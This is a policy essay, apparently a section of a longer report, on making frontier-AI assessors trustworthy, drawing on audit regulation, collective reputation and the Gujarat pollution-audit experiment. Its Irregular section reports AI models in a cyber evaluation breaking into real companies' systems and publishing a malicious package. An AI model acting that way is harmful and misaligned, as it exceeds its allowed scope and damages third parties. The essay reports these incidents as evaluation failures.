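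The regulator is to review UKAS's performance and set up a board to monitor it, and the government expects UKAS to make more unannounced and randomised inspections. The white paper acknowledges that the role of accreditation does not include considering "whether construction products are safe", so an accredited certifier will have to meet further conditions to get a licence.

None of this is law yet. The consultation closed on 20 May 2026, according to Parry's *CIOB Response to the Construction Products Reform White Paper* (2026). The housing ministry's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report Government Response* (MHCLG, 2026) schedules the legislation for 2027 to 2029, at least ten years after the fire. Britain has too few certifiers, so it will continue to accept assessments by EU-recognised bodies, which will not need a licence. A manufacturer may therefore be able to avoid a strict British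 certifier by using one abroad.

### The leaked inspection lists

American company auditors have a more powerful overseer, the PCAOB, on which Brundage and colleagues would model an overseer of AI auditors. The PCAOB reads the files of finished audits and can fine a firm or ban it from auditing listed companies. It inspects only a small share of each large firm's audits, so it's important that the firm doesn't know in advance which ones.

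KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, did badly in these inspections in the mid-2010s. In 2015 it hired a PCAOB inspector, who brought confidential material, including the list of KPMG audits the PCAOB planned to inspect that year. Other people at the PCAOB leaked later lists, and according to the SEC, one of them was looking for a job at KPMG. In 2016 senior KPMG partners used a list to have staff review the chosen audits and improve the files before the inspectors saw them. The scheme ended in 2017 after a KPMG partner reported it and the firm informed the regulators. In 2019 KPMG admitted the facts and paid $50 million in a settlement that also covered staff cheating on training exams.

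Suppose a firm carries out 1,000 audits, 30% of them have serious faults, and the PCAOB inspects 50. The inspectors should find about 15 faulty audits. If the firm knows in advance which 50 they will inspect and repairs those files, they will find none, although about 285 of the other 950 audits will still be faulty. The public would think the firm had solved its problem, when the share of faulty audits had fallen only from 30% to 28.5%.

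The prospect of a job can therefore capture an overseer's staff as well as an assessor's. But KPMG would probably not have taken such risks if the inspections had made no difference to it. The PCAOB could punish KPMG and publish its inspection results, while UKAS's clients had less to fear from UKAS.

### Whether inspections improve audits

Some foreign governments have refused to let the PCAOB inspect local auditors of companies listed in the United States. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) used these refusals as a natural experiment. Auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect more often warned that a client might go out of business and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also manipulated profits less. The two groups of auditors had shown no observable difference before inspections began, and the effect appeared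 in countries with and without a local audit regulator.

The nervous auditors' clients also manipulated profits less. Auditors might issue more warnings to protect themselves, whether or not the warnings are justified, but that would not explain this difference in their clients' behavior.

Inspections also seem to improve work that the inspectors never look at. *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality* (Fung, Raman and Zhu, 2017) studied companies from 55 countries that were not listed in the United States but used auditors registered with the PCAOB. After an auditor's first inspection, its audits of these companies improved, beyond any effect of the threat of inspection. Auditors could not have produced this result by tidying up only the files they expected the PCAOB to read.

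DeFond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, conclude that inspections improve internal control audits by prompting auditors to correct their faults. They also give reasons to expect inspections to fail. The PCAOB does not choose audits at random, so the faults it finds may not be typical of the firm. A firm that corrects them may also have to charge more and give more unfavourable opinions, and clients may dismiss it for either. The same pressure leads New York's garages to pass cars that pollute too much.

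Oversight can offset that pressure if it makes strict work more profitable. Aobdia and Shroff (2017) found that inspected foreign auditors gained about 4% to 6% in market share after the PCAOB published their inspection reports. *Do U.S. Investors Value Foreign Component Auditors?* cites their study as evidence that inspections raise investors' confidence. In *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015) used the fact that inspections affected different American companies at different times. Once the inspections applied to a company, investors reacted more strongly to surprises in its reported profits, which suggests that they found its accounts more believable.

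These studies are observational and infer audit quality from indirect signs. But they use different comparisons and find effects in the same direction, so PCAOB inspections probably improved audits. That is evidence for using inspectors who have legal powers and read finished work. It is much weaker evidence for accreditation like that of UKAS, which mainly examined procedures.

### The PCAOB in 2026

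The PCAOB these studies measured is changing. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it and move its work to the SEC, but the plan failed in the Senate. The SEC, which controls the PCAOB's budget, approved $362.1 million for 2026, a 9.4% cut (SEC (2026)). Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year* reports fewer enforcement actions in 2025 than in 2024.

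Demetrios Logothetis, whom the SEC appointed chairman of the PCAOB in January, spent forty years at EY, one of the largest firms the PCAOB inspects (SEC, 2026). He plans to overhaul the inspection programme (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). The PCAOB has delayed a new standard on firms' quality control, and Logothetis has ordered a consultation that is expected to ask which of its requirements are unnecessary (Mondaq, 2026, *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities*). In August the PCAOB was also preparing to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

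Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, argues that oversight should not burden businesses too heavily and that careful spending and effective regulation go together. A former EY partner also knows a lot about how audits go wrong. It is too early to tell whether audits have suffered. But in under two years politicians have changed the PCAOB's leadership, funding and priorities without any leak or bribe, and they could do the same to an overseer of AI auditors.

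### Europe's certifiers after PIP

After the PIP breast implant scandal, the European Union made it much harder to be approved as a certifier of medical devices (a "notified body"). Until then, each country had supervised its own notified bodies, and a manufacturer could apply to any of about 80 across the EU. From 2013, experts from the European Commission and other member states joined the national authority in examining them, which made it harder for a country to be lenient with a local certifier. The number of notified bodies fell below 60 within a few years, as some lost their approval and others gave up the work.

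A 2017 law then made all of them apply again under stricter rules. They needed more in-house medical expertise, and they had to inspect manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years. When the law took effect in May 2021, only about 20 had been approved. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications for certificates under the new rules, and the notified bodies had issued 1,990. The EU feared shortages, so in 2023 it gave manufacturers of most existing medical devices until the end of 2027 or 2028 to comply.

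When certifiers are scarce, they have little financial reason to be lenient, because they can quickly replace a client they fail and manufacturers cannot easily shop around. But long queues also give certifiers a reason to hurry, and patients may wait longer for useful devices. There is little direct evidence yet on whether devices have become safer.

Frontier AI has only a few dozen assessors. If accreditation were as strict from the start as Europe's was in 2021, there might be too few left to assess even a handful of developers. Accrediting assessors gradually, for one kind of test at a time, would reduce that risk, but weaker assessors would stay in business longer.

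### Certificates for AI management systems

AI companies can already get a certificate from an accredited auditor for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems published in December 2023. A company that follows it must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, keep records, audit itself and correct the faults it finds. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate from Schellman, an audit firm accredited by the American body ANAB.

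The certificate covers the company's management system and does not mean that anyone has found Claude, or any other model, to be safe. The auditor checks that the company has a procedure for assessing risks, such as whether a model can help build a weapon or deceives its users, and has followed it. She need not test the model for those risks. ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids companies to display a management-system mark in a way that suggests their product is certified.

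The company also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. Suppose two developers find that their models give a beginner significant help with a biological weapon. One has decided in advance that this is unacceptable and cancels the release. The other has decided that the risk is acceptable if it monitors users, and goes ahead. If both have documented their reasoning and followed their procedures, both could keep their certificates. An auditor might question the second decision, but the standard has no fixed limit for her to enforce, such as the safety factor of 1.3 that dam engineers customarily use.

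ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets rules specifically for bodies that certify AI management systems. It adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1 by specifying what auditors must know about AI and how to calculate the time an audit needs. Anthropic's first certificate predates these rules. They should make it harder for a firm that knows only about office procedures to certify an AI company, but the audit still does not test models. An accreditation body that applies the rules checks how a certifier audits a developer's risk management, which puts it even further from the model than UKAS was from the cladding.

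A certificate can still be useful, because proper records of a developer's risk decisions give embedded evaluators something to examine, and a named person responsible for a safeguard is easier to question than a committee. The certificate may cover only some of the company's products or offices, so a customer should check its scope and look elsewhere for evidence about the model.

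## How one assessor's failure spreads distrust to others

Most people who see a certificate know little about the assessor that issued it, so when one assessor turns out to have passed something dangerous, they have to guess whether the others are any better.

Suppose 1,000 AI systems apply for a certificate and half of them meet the standard. Every assessor passes the 500 good systems. Sound assessors also wrongly pass 10% of the bad ones, and captured assessors pass them all. If readers think 10% of assessors are captured, they expect sound assessors to handle 450 bad systems and pass 45, and captured assessors to handle 50 and pass them all. That makes 95 wrong passes and 500 right ones, so the chance that a certified system meets the standard is 500/595, or 84%.

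Then a scandal breaks, and readers come to think that 40% of assessors are captured. They now expect 30 wrong passes from sound assessors and 200 from captured ones. The chance that a certified system meets the standard falls to 500/730, or 68%. If c is the share of assessors that readers believe to be captured, the general formula for this example is

P(meets the standard, given a pass) = 1 / (1.1 + 0.9c)

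| Share of assessors believed captured | Wrong passes expected | Chance that a pass is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 91% |
| 10% | 95 | 84% |
| 40% | 230 | 68% |
| All | 500 | 50% |

A sound assessor's pass is right 91% of the time in every row. But readers who cannot tell which assessors are sound give its pass the same 68% chance of being right as any other.

### How far belief should move

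Whether a jump from 10% to 40% is reasonable depends mostly on why the assessor failed. If one manager forged results to hide a missed deadline, there is little reason to distrust other firms. There is more reason if the assessor gave in to its client because the client chose and paid it, since nearly all its competitors face the same pressure.

Readers seldom know at first why an assessor failed. Suppose they think that 10% of the other assessors are captured, as before, if the cause was specific to that firm, but 70% are if the cause was shared. If they consider the two equally likely, they should expect 40% to be captured. That estimate should return to 10% if an investigator then shows that the cause was specific to the firm, and rise to 70% if the investigator shows that it was shared, in which case a pass would be right only 58% of the time.

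| Cause of the failure | What else deserves less trust |
|---|---|
| One employee forged results | Other reports by that employee |
| The firm rewards staff for keeping clients | Everything the firm has assessed |
| A flawed test that several assessors use | Every result from that test, whoever ran it |
| Pressure from a donor | Other assessors that depend on the same donor |
| A standard that leaves out the main danger | Every certificate issued under that standard |
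| An accreditation body that did not look | Every assessor that body accredited |

Distrust can spread between assessors that share an accreditation body. In the Grenfell case, UKAS accredited both the British certifier and the fire-testing laboratory, so evidence that it had been too trusting of one was a reason to examine the other more closely.

Exposing a bad assessor can also raise trust in the rest. If readers were sure that exactly one of ten assessors was captured but didn't know which, naming it would clear the other nine, and trust in a pass from any of them would rise from 84% to 91%. The effect also depends on how the failure was found. If an accreditation body caught the assessor in a routine check that all its competitors had passed, the competitors deserve more trust than before. They deserve less if a journalist found the failure by chance after years of clean inspections,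 because the same inspections may have missed the same fault in them.

### Why lost trust can last

Economists call the trust that members of a group share because outsiders cannot tell them apart collective reputation. In *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, Tirole (1996) modelled how this reputation depends on the behaviour of individual members and on the group's past. His main example was corruption, but the model fits assessors well.

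In the working-paper version, Tirole (1993) assumes that some people are always honest, some always cheat, and the rest, whom he calls opportunists, do whatever pays. A customer has only a partial view of anyone's past. If she trusts someone she gives him valuable work, and if not she gives him a lesser job in which cheating would hurt her less. In the simplest case, opportunists stay honest if

G < x × δ × (B − b)

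Here G is the gain from cheating once, x is the chance that a customer finds out about past cheating, and B − b is how much more a trusted person earns than a distrusted one. The discount factor δ reflects both impatience and the chance of leaving the trade.

Opportunists have a reason to stay honest only while customers trust people with clean records. If customers suspect everyone, a clean record brings no extra benefit, so opportunists cheat and the suspicion is justified. The same group can therefore settle into honesty or corruption, depending on its history.

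The model also explains why newcomers can inherit distrust. Suppose 20% of assessors in a field are always honest, 10% always cheat and 70% are opportunists. A fifth leave each year and new ones replace them. If an assessor has ever cheated, readers have a 40% chance each year of finding out. They rely on an assessor with a clean record only if they are at least 80% sure it is honest. Being trusted is worth an extra $500,000 a year, and cheating brings in $100,000 a year. With a 10% yearly discount on top of the risk of leaving, δ is 0.72. The right-hand side of the condition is $144,000, which is more than the gain from cheating, so opportunists stay honest and readers can be 93% sure of an assessor with a clean record.

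Suppose that for one year the temptation is so great that every opportunist cheats. They have no reason to stop afterwards, because readers may discover the old offence whether or not there are new ones. In the next year, even if all the newcomers are honest, readers can be only 46% sure of an assessor with a clean record. That figure doesn't pass 80% until the sixth year, so a newcomer faces five years of suspicion whatever it does. Cheating through those years is worth about $288,000 to it today, while the trust it gives up later is worth at most $138,000. So it cheats, the next year's newcomers face the same choice, and the suspicion never ends. Tirole describes later generations as suffering from the "original sin" of their elders.

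Short crackdowns fail because, after one honest year, too many past cheats remain for newcomers to expect much trust. With these invented figures, a crackdown would have to keep everyone honest for three years before honesty could be worthwhile again. Tirole warns that he gives only an example of corruption rising more easily than it falls and has no general proof.

His result also requires that customers cannot tell newcomers from veterans. That assumption is doubtful for AI, where anyone can look up when an assessor was founded. A new assessor might escape the distrust caused by an old scandal, unless it hired most of its staff from the disgraced firm.

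### The reputation commons

In *Strategic Responses to the Reputation Commons Problem*, King, Lenox and Barnett (2002) compare an industry's reputation to a common pasture. Each firm can save money by cutting corners, but when one is caught, the reputation of all of them suffers. A careful firm can try to show outsiders that it is different or join its rivals in setting rules for the whole industry.

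An assessor acting alone may do little to protect the field's reputation. *Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies*, which examines European chlorine companies, argues that an industry's reputation is increasingly a "weak link" good, one that depends on the worst member. If that is true of AI assessors, a respected one could do more for the field's reputation by helping a weak competitor than by improving its own tests, though it would have to pay for help that benefits everybody.

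The loss of trust also changes which assessors can stay in business. In the example of 1,000 systems, imagine that developers pay an assessor $10,000 for each percentage point by which its pass raises readers' confidence above 50%. A pass earns $340,000 before the scandal, when it adds 34 points, and $185,000 afterwards, when it adds 18.5. If sound work costs $200,000, the honest assessor goes from a profit of $140,000 to a loss of $15,000, while a captured assessor that spends $50,000 on a superficial test still makes $135,000. If honest assessors then leave, the captured share rises and the price of a pass keeps falling, eventually to zero.

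Readers who could recognise the honest assessor would value its pass at 41 points, or $410,000. The assessor therefore has good reason to publish evidence of its quality, if readers can check that evidence.

A shared reputation gives assessors a reason to watch one another, as kosher agencies do, but it can also discourage them from reporting fraud. An assessor that exposes a rival's forged reports may win some of the rival's clients, but it may also reduce what it can charge for its own work. It is more likely to speak up if it can show at the same time that the cause was specific to the rival.

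### Arthur Andersen and other auditors

The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. On 10 January 2002, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, admitted that staff had destroyed a large number of Enron documents. *Shredded Reputation* (Chaney and Philipich, 2002) found that shares in Andersen's other large clients fell by about 2% on average over the next three days, after allowing for movements in the whole market. Clients of Andersen's Houston office, which had audited Enron, lost more. This is consistent with investors trusting Andersen's audits less, especially those by the Houston office.

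Nelson, Price and Rountree (2008) disputed this in *The Market Reaction to Arthur Andersen's Role in the Enron Scandal*. Andersen had many clients in energy and a few other industries that received bad news at the same time. After controlling for this, they found little sign that clients had suffered because Andersen audited them. The same objection applies to the Houston result, since Houston has many energy companies.

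American share prices are also hard to interpret because investors can sue an auditor. If Andersen was about to go bankrupt, investors in its clients lost a possible source of compensation, so the clients' shares could fall even if nobody thought less of Andersen's audits. Evidence from Germany and Japan mostly avoids this problem because lawsuits against auditors mattered little there.

In Germany, KPMG had approved the accounts of ComROAD, a technology company that had invented nearly all its sales. Weber, Willenborg and Zhang (2008) found in *Does Auditor Reputation Matter?* that KPMG's other German clients lost about 3% of their value around the main news events in the case. The losses were larger for companies whose investors probably needed a good audit more. More clients than usual also dropped KPMG that year, mostly small companies and ones that had recently gone public.

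Japan's regulator suspended ChuoAoyama, one of the country's largest audit firms, for two months in 2006 after it failed to stop a huge fraud at the cosmetics company Kanebo. According to Skinner and Srinivasan's *Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation* (2012), about a quarter of the firm's clients left. Larger clients and those with better growth prospects were the most likely to leave, which suggests they cared about their auditor's reputation. The suspension also gave clients a practical reason to leave, so not every departure was a sign of distrust. ChuoAoyama closed in 2007, after another scandal.

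These studies show distrust spreading from one audit to the same firm's other audits. They don't show that people stopped trusting rival firms, which gained clients. Most of Andersen's listed clients in America moved to the four remaining large firms, and some of ChuoAoyama's clients went to a new Japanese firm that PwC, ChuoAoyama's international partner, had set up.

It is less clear that Andersen's rivals deserved this distrust. *Was Arthur Andersen Different?* (Eisenberg and Macey, 2004) compared how often about 1,000 large American companies had to correct their published accounts between 1997 and 2001. Andersen's clients did so no more often than similar clients of other large firms. Corrections are a crude measure, and they miss frauds that nobody has found. But if Andersen's ordinary work was about as good as its competitors', investors had as much reason to worry about the competitors'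 clients as about Andersen's other clients.

### Carmakers and dairies

Distrust can spread between competing companies. *Firms and Collective Reputation*, by Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, examines American sales of other German cars after Volkswagen's emissions deception. It uses a statistical model of how buyers choose between cars, and compares the German makers with others before and after the news. The 2019 version estimates that BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart lost sales of roughly 100,000 cars, worth around $5 billion.

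The researchers attribute most of the other German carmakers' lost sales to damage to the reputation of German engineering. Some buyers also gave up on diesel, which hurt carmakers that sold it. Some people who would have bought a Volkswagen chose another German car instead, but these sales didn't make up for those the other makers lost because they shared a nationality with Volkswagen.

Chinese dairies suffered much more in 2008, when inspectors found the industrial chemical melamine in the baby formula of 22 companies. About 300,000 babies became ill and six died. In *Collective Reputation in Trade* (2022), Bai, Gazze and Wang used customs records and official inspection results to track each firm's exports. Export revenue at the firms with contaminated products fell by 84% relative to the trend in other Chinese industries, and the scandal's effect on the other dairies was 64% as large.

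Dairies that inspectors had cleared did no better than uninspected ones. Foreign buyers may have distrusted the inspectors, who before the scandal had exempted Sanlu, the company at its centre, from routine checks. Another possible explanation is that several governments banned all Chinese dairy products, including those from clean firms. In either case, passing an official inspection did little to help exporters when they most needed it. Foreign brands gained as worried Chinese parents bought imported formula.

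Whether rivals gain or lose seems to depend on how similar they look and how much choice customers have. Lang and Stulz (1992) found a comparable pattern in *Contagion and Competitive Intra-Industry Effects of Bankruptcy Announcements*. When a company announced bankruptcy, its competitors' shares fell by 1% on average, and by more when they had usually moved with the bankrupt company's shares. In industries with few competitors and little debt, the competitors' shares rose instead.

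AI assessment has few competitors, which suggests that one assessor's failure would benefit its rivals. But distrust could also spread to those rivals, because the assessors have overlapping donors, methods and backgrounds, and most readers could not name two of them.

### Irregular

Irregular, an Israeli security company, tests how well unreleased AI models can hack. In one 2026 test, it examined whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, its engineers invented a company name that happened to match a real internet domain, and the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. The models stayed inside the simulation in most runs, but in a handful they attacked the real company, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise.

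Anthropic seems to have found the problem before Irregular did. Anthropic says it began reviewing its test records and stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, then notified Irregular on 27 July. On 30 July, it disclosed that its models had entered three organisations' systems. OpenAI acknowledged a similar incident on 4 August. Meta did so the next day and blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", according to *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026). Google followed on 18 September. Its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*.

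The slow disclosure made it hard to know whom to distrust. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, points out that four developers losing control of four models would raise concerns about what models can do, whereas one badly configured test raises concerns about how a supplier was managed. In early August, Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reported that Irregular had declined to say whether other clients were affected. Readers therefore had to judge the whole industry without knowing how widespread the problem was.

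Irregular later said that all the disclosures came from one test scenario and were "not materially separate incidents". It has an interest in counting them that way, and it still gave no total. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that Irregular's report contained "a lot of marketing spin". Irregular also played down the attacks as unsophisticated, although Anthropic had said that one of its models went to great lengths to publish a malicious software package. But nobody has publicly contradicted Irregular's main claim that the incidents had a common cause.

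The failure was one of containment, and there is no sign that Irregular was lenient towards a client. Its later report on an OpenAI model, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, and concluded that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. These worrying findings are only weak evidence of independence, because a developer may be happy to advertise a powerful model.

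Some of the causes of Irregular's failure could affect other assessors. The company says it usually has 48 to 72 hours to finish this kind of evaluation, and its chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure (Bloomberg, *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*). Other assessors are also short of time. The fault was also hard to spot because it occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. A reviewer who checked 1,000 at random would have had less than a 10% chance of seeing it. An assessor that has found nothing in a small sample of its own records therefore can't rule out the same problem.

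Distrust can also spread through shared methods. Irregular's *A Frontier Fortnight* reports that Anthropic used Irregular's SOLVE scoring framework to evaluate Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic also used the hacking benchmark CyScenarioBench to evaluate Claude Opus 5, and Irregular used it to test Astra. An error in such a benchmark could distort the results of two competing developers, whoever ran the tests. The known fault was in the set-up of one scenario, so it does not cast doubt on SOLVE or CyScenarioBench.

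Nobody appears to have measured how the incidents affected trust in Irregular or other assessors. Irregular is a private company with no share price to study, and it doesn't publish which clients join or leave. Developers' actions since then are ambiguous. OpenAI let Irregular publish its assessment of Astra after the incidents, but Irregular doesn't give the dates of the tests, which may have taken place before them. ITPro's list of the four assessors in OpenAI's November programme doesn't include Irregular, but none of the four jobs was the kind of hacking test that Irregular specialises in.

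Anthropic's response also affected other assessors. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic has resumed external cyber evaluations under new rules for every partner that runs them on its own systems. That is a sensible precaution when the cause may be shared, and it does not show that Anthropic had lost confidence in the other assessors.

A survey taken before and after July might not have settled the matter either, because too much other bad news arrived at the same time, as it had for Andersen's clients in January 2002. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that month, and in August the UK AI Security Institute reported that a model had attacked real developers during one of the institute's own tests, in which the institute had deliberately allowed internet access.

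Better records would at least show which results a fault affects. *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary in SC Media, proposes that clients be able to find out, months later, whether their tests used a configuration that turned out to be faulty. If a fault affected 30 of an assessor's 1,000 results, such records would let the assessor withdraw those 30 and defend the rest, whereas without them readers would have reason to doubt all 1,000.

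### Too few assessors to drop one

A failed assessor is easy to drop when others can take over its work. Suppose 50 assessors can each do eight assessments a year, and developers need 360. If one is removed, the rest can still do 392. But if there are only five assessors and developers need 36 assessments, removing one leaves capacity for only 32. Either four models go without an assessment or the remaining assessors rush, and Lahav gave rushing as one of the causes of Irregular's error.

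Since Andersen's collapse, large companies have had only four big audit firms to choose from. In 2005 KPMG admitted selling fraudulent tax shelters in the United States. A criminal conviction might have destroyed the firm, as one had destroyed Andersen, although the Supreme Court overturned Andersen's conviction that same year. Prosecutors agreed to suspend the charge against KPMG in return for $456 million and outside supervision. Many observers thought they did so partly because they feared leaving only three big firms.

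An assessor that expects this kind of leniency has less reason to be honest. In the starting case of the honesty condition, exposure ends the assessor's business, so cheating pays only if a false pass is worth more than $0.9 million. If clients have no other assessor to use and exposure costs the assessor only 30% of its future profits, the threshold drops to $0.27 million.

Frontier AI is close to the case with five assessors, at least for specialised work. Four of the leading developers used Irregular for hacking tests, and another assessor would need skilled staff, secure equipment and the developers' confidence before it could take over. Demand is also rising. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that at the start of December the White House's Super Intelligence Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. A developer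 with less than a month to find an auditor will be reluctant to reject one over a past mistake. If clients keep using an assessor in these conditions, that is poor evidence that they trust it.

### The cost of undeserved trust

A fall in trust is harmful only if it leaves assessors less trusted than they should be. Suppose 40% of assessors are captured but readers believe the figure is 10%. They expect 95 wrong passes among the 1,000 systems, but there are 230. A hospital that relies on a certified system only when it is at least 80% sure the pass is correct will accept every pass, even though it should run its own tests. A scandal that raises the hospital's estimate of captured assessors to 40% hurts the honest ones, but it protects patients because the hospital then runs those tests.

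People responsible for an industry's reputation may protect it in a way that hurts the public. After a catastrophic leak at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal in 1984, the American chemical industry adopted a joint safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) found that an accident at one chemical company had lowered the share prices of others, and that this effect weakened after the programme began. But *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that the programme's members were reducing their pollution more slowly than companies outside it. The programme had no real penalties at the time.

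A joint code for AI assessors could likewise shield them from one another's scandals before anyone has checked whether they follow it.

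## Separating payment, rechecking results and punishing false reports

A code of conduct does little to keep assessors honest unless somebody checks their work and punishes false reports. The best evidence that such measures work comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Four economists and the state's pollution regulator changed how auditors there were chosen, paid and checked, and compared the results with those of the old system.

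### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 a court order has required Gujarat's more polluting factories to have a yearly audit. An auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollution in the air and waste water, and reports to the regulator. The formal rules were strict. Audit teams had to include qualified engineers and chemists and renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false reports. But the plant chose and paid the auditor, and hardly anyone checked the readings. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit would have cost about 40,000 at a textile factory, the most common kind of plant, so many auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

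Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly divided 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat into two groups. The old system continued at 240 plants. At the other 233, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, called back-checks, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also paid for accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

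Near the end of the experiment, engineers also visited a sample of plants still audited under the old system, without telling the auditors. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the plants' actual pollution.

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 85% | 56% |
| New system | 67% | 62% |

Under the old system, then, auditors falsely reported about 29 readings in every 100 as legal. The new system cut that by roughly 80%.

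The readings for soot and dust suggest that auditors wrote down plausible numbers because it was cheaper than measuring. Under the old system they reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the back-checks found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. Some of the plants that auditors placed just inside the limit were in fact very clean, so the true reading would have pleased the client.

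Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come from better firms joining the new system. But auditors under the new rules still placed 39% of soot readings just inside the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

### How the plants responded

About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reductions, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This makes sense because, once audits were honest, the dirtiest plants were the most likely to face a serious penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power in fewer than 10% of cases when a plant was up to 1.5 times over the limit, but in more than 70% when a plant was over ten times the limit.

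The size of the reduction in pollution is less certain than the improvement in reporting. A few plants under the old system had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations. The reduction was mostly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the economists' own research network, reports a 28% cut in "air and water pollutants", which makes the result sound broader than it was.

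Duflo and colleagues estimate the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit of cleaner air and water at about $7,300, though they call these numbers far from definitive.

### What the experiment cannot separate

The experiment included too few plants to test each change separately, so nobody knows how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the central pool, the higher fee, the back-checks or the bonus. The changes also depend on one another. Lenient auditors would still get the most work if they were paid a flat fee from a pool but plants could choose among them. Randomly assigned auditors could take the fee without doing the audit, or sell the plant a good report, if nobody checked their work.

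There are some hints that the bonus and the back-checks each affected what auditors reported. When the bonus began, reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at plants under the new system but not at the others. Auditors who had recently had a back-check also reported more accurately at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realised that engineers might turn up there too.

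The bonus alone was probably too small to explain the change. The most accurate auditors earned 17,500 rupees more per audit than the least accurate, but doing the work properly cost about 26,000 rupees more than inventing the readings. An auditor who cared only about that year's pay would have kept inventing them. The auditors probably also worried about losing their certification or future work.

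The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers acknowledge that in the long run auditors might start to collude with the people who check them.

### What Gujarat kept

The regulator's leadership approved all the main changes in 2012, but needed the court's permission and could not start until January 2015. Software now assigns auditors to plants at random across the state, so neither plants nor officials can choose, and plants pay a fixed fee. But *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), published by 3ie, which helped fund the experiment, found that the regulator had still not introduced on-site back-checks and that its own officials were reading the audit reports instead. A former official told 3ie that the regulator had adopted only the suggestions that were "practicable". A lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, may have prevented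 it from adopting the rest.

Gujarat therefore kept the parts of the reform that software could handle and left out the part that catches false readings. The experiment can't show how well this reduced version works.

Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered the scheme but kept their old rules, under which factories certify themselves. In August 2025 the national government issued rules for environmental audits across India. The rules assign registered auditors at random, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025). Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that gaps in transparency and jurisdiction could still undermine the auditors' credibility.

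### Pooled funds

If developers pay into a shared fund, an assessor's fee no longer depends on satisfying a particular client. Koivula and Tlaie propose an AI Assessment Fund, to which each leading developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this at $10 million to $50 million per company, in the same range as the audit fees of large American companies. An independent non-profit would run the fund, decide which assessors qualify, and choose and pay them.

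Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, proposes that governments contribute as well. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has also endorsed pooling.

The fund is affordable, so the harder problem is who controls the money. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, to provide the initial capital. If contributions are voluntary, developers can threaten to stop paying when they dislike the fund's choices. An assessor that offends the managers of a single large fund could also lose all its work, whereas one with five separate clients would lose a fifth by offending one of them. The researchers in the Gujarat experiment raised the money themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether an industry-funded pool stays independent. A compulsory levy would be safer, with a rule that managers can remove an assessor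 only for stated faults.

A pool removes the client's fee as a reason for leniency, but not the hope of being let back in.

### Assignment by a third party

If someone else assigns the assessor, a developer cannot reward leniency by hiring the same assessor again. This works only if the developer must admit whoever is assigned. A developer that is allowed to refuse one assessor after another on security grounds is still choosing its own assessor. Gujarat's plants could in principle lose their water and electricity for failing to submit an audit, but about 30% submitted none in a given year, often claiming that the rules did not apply to them.

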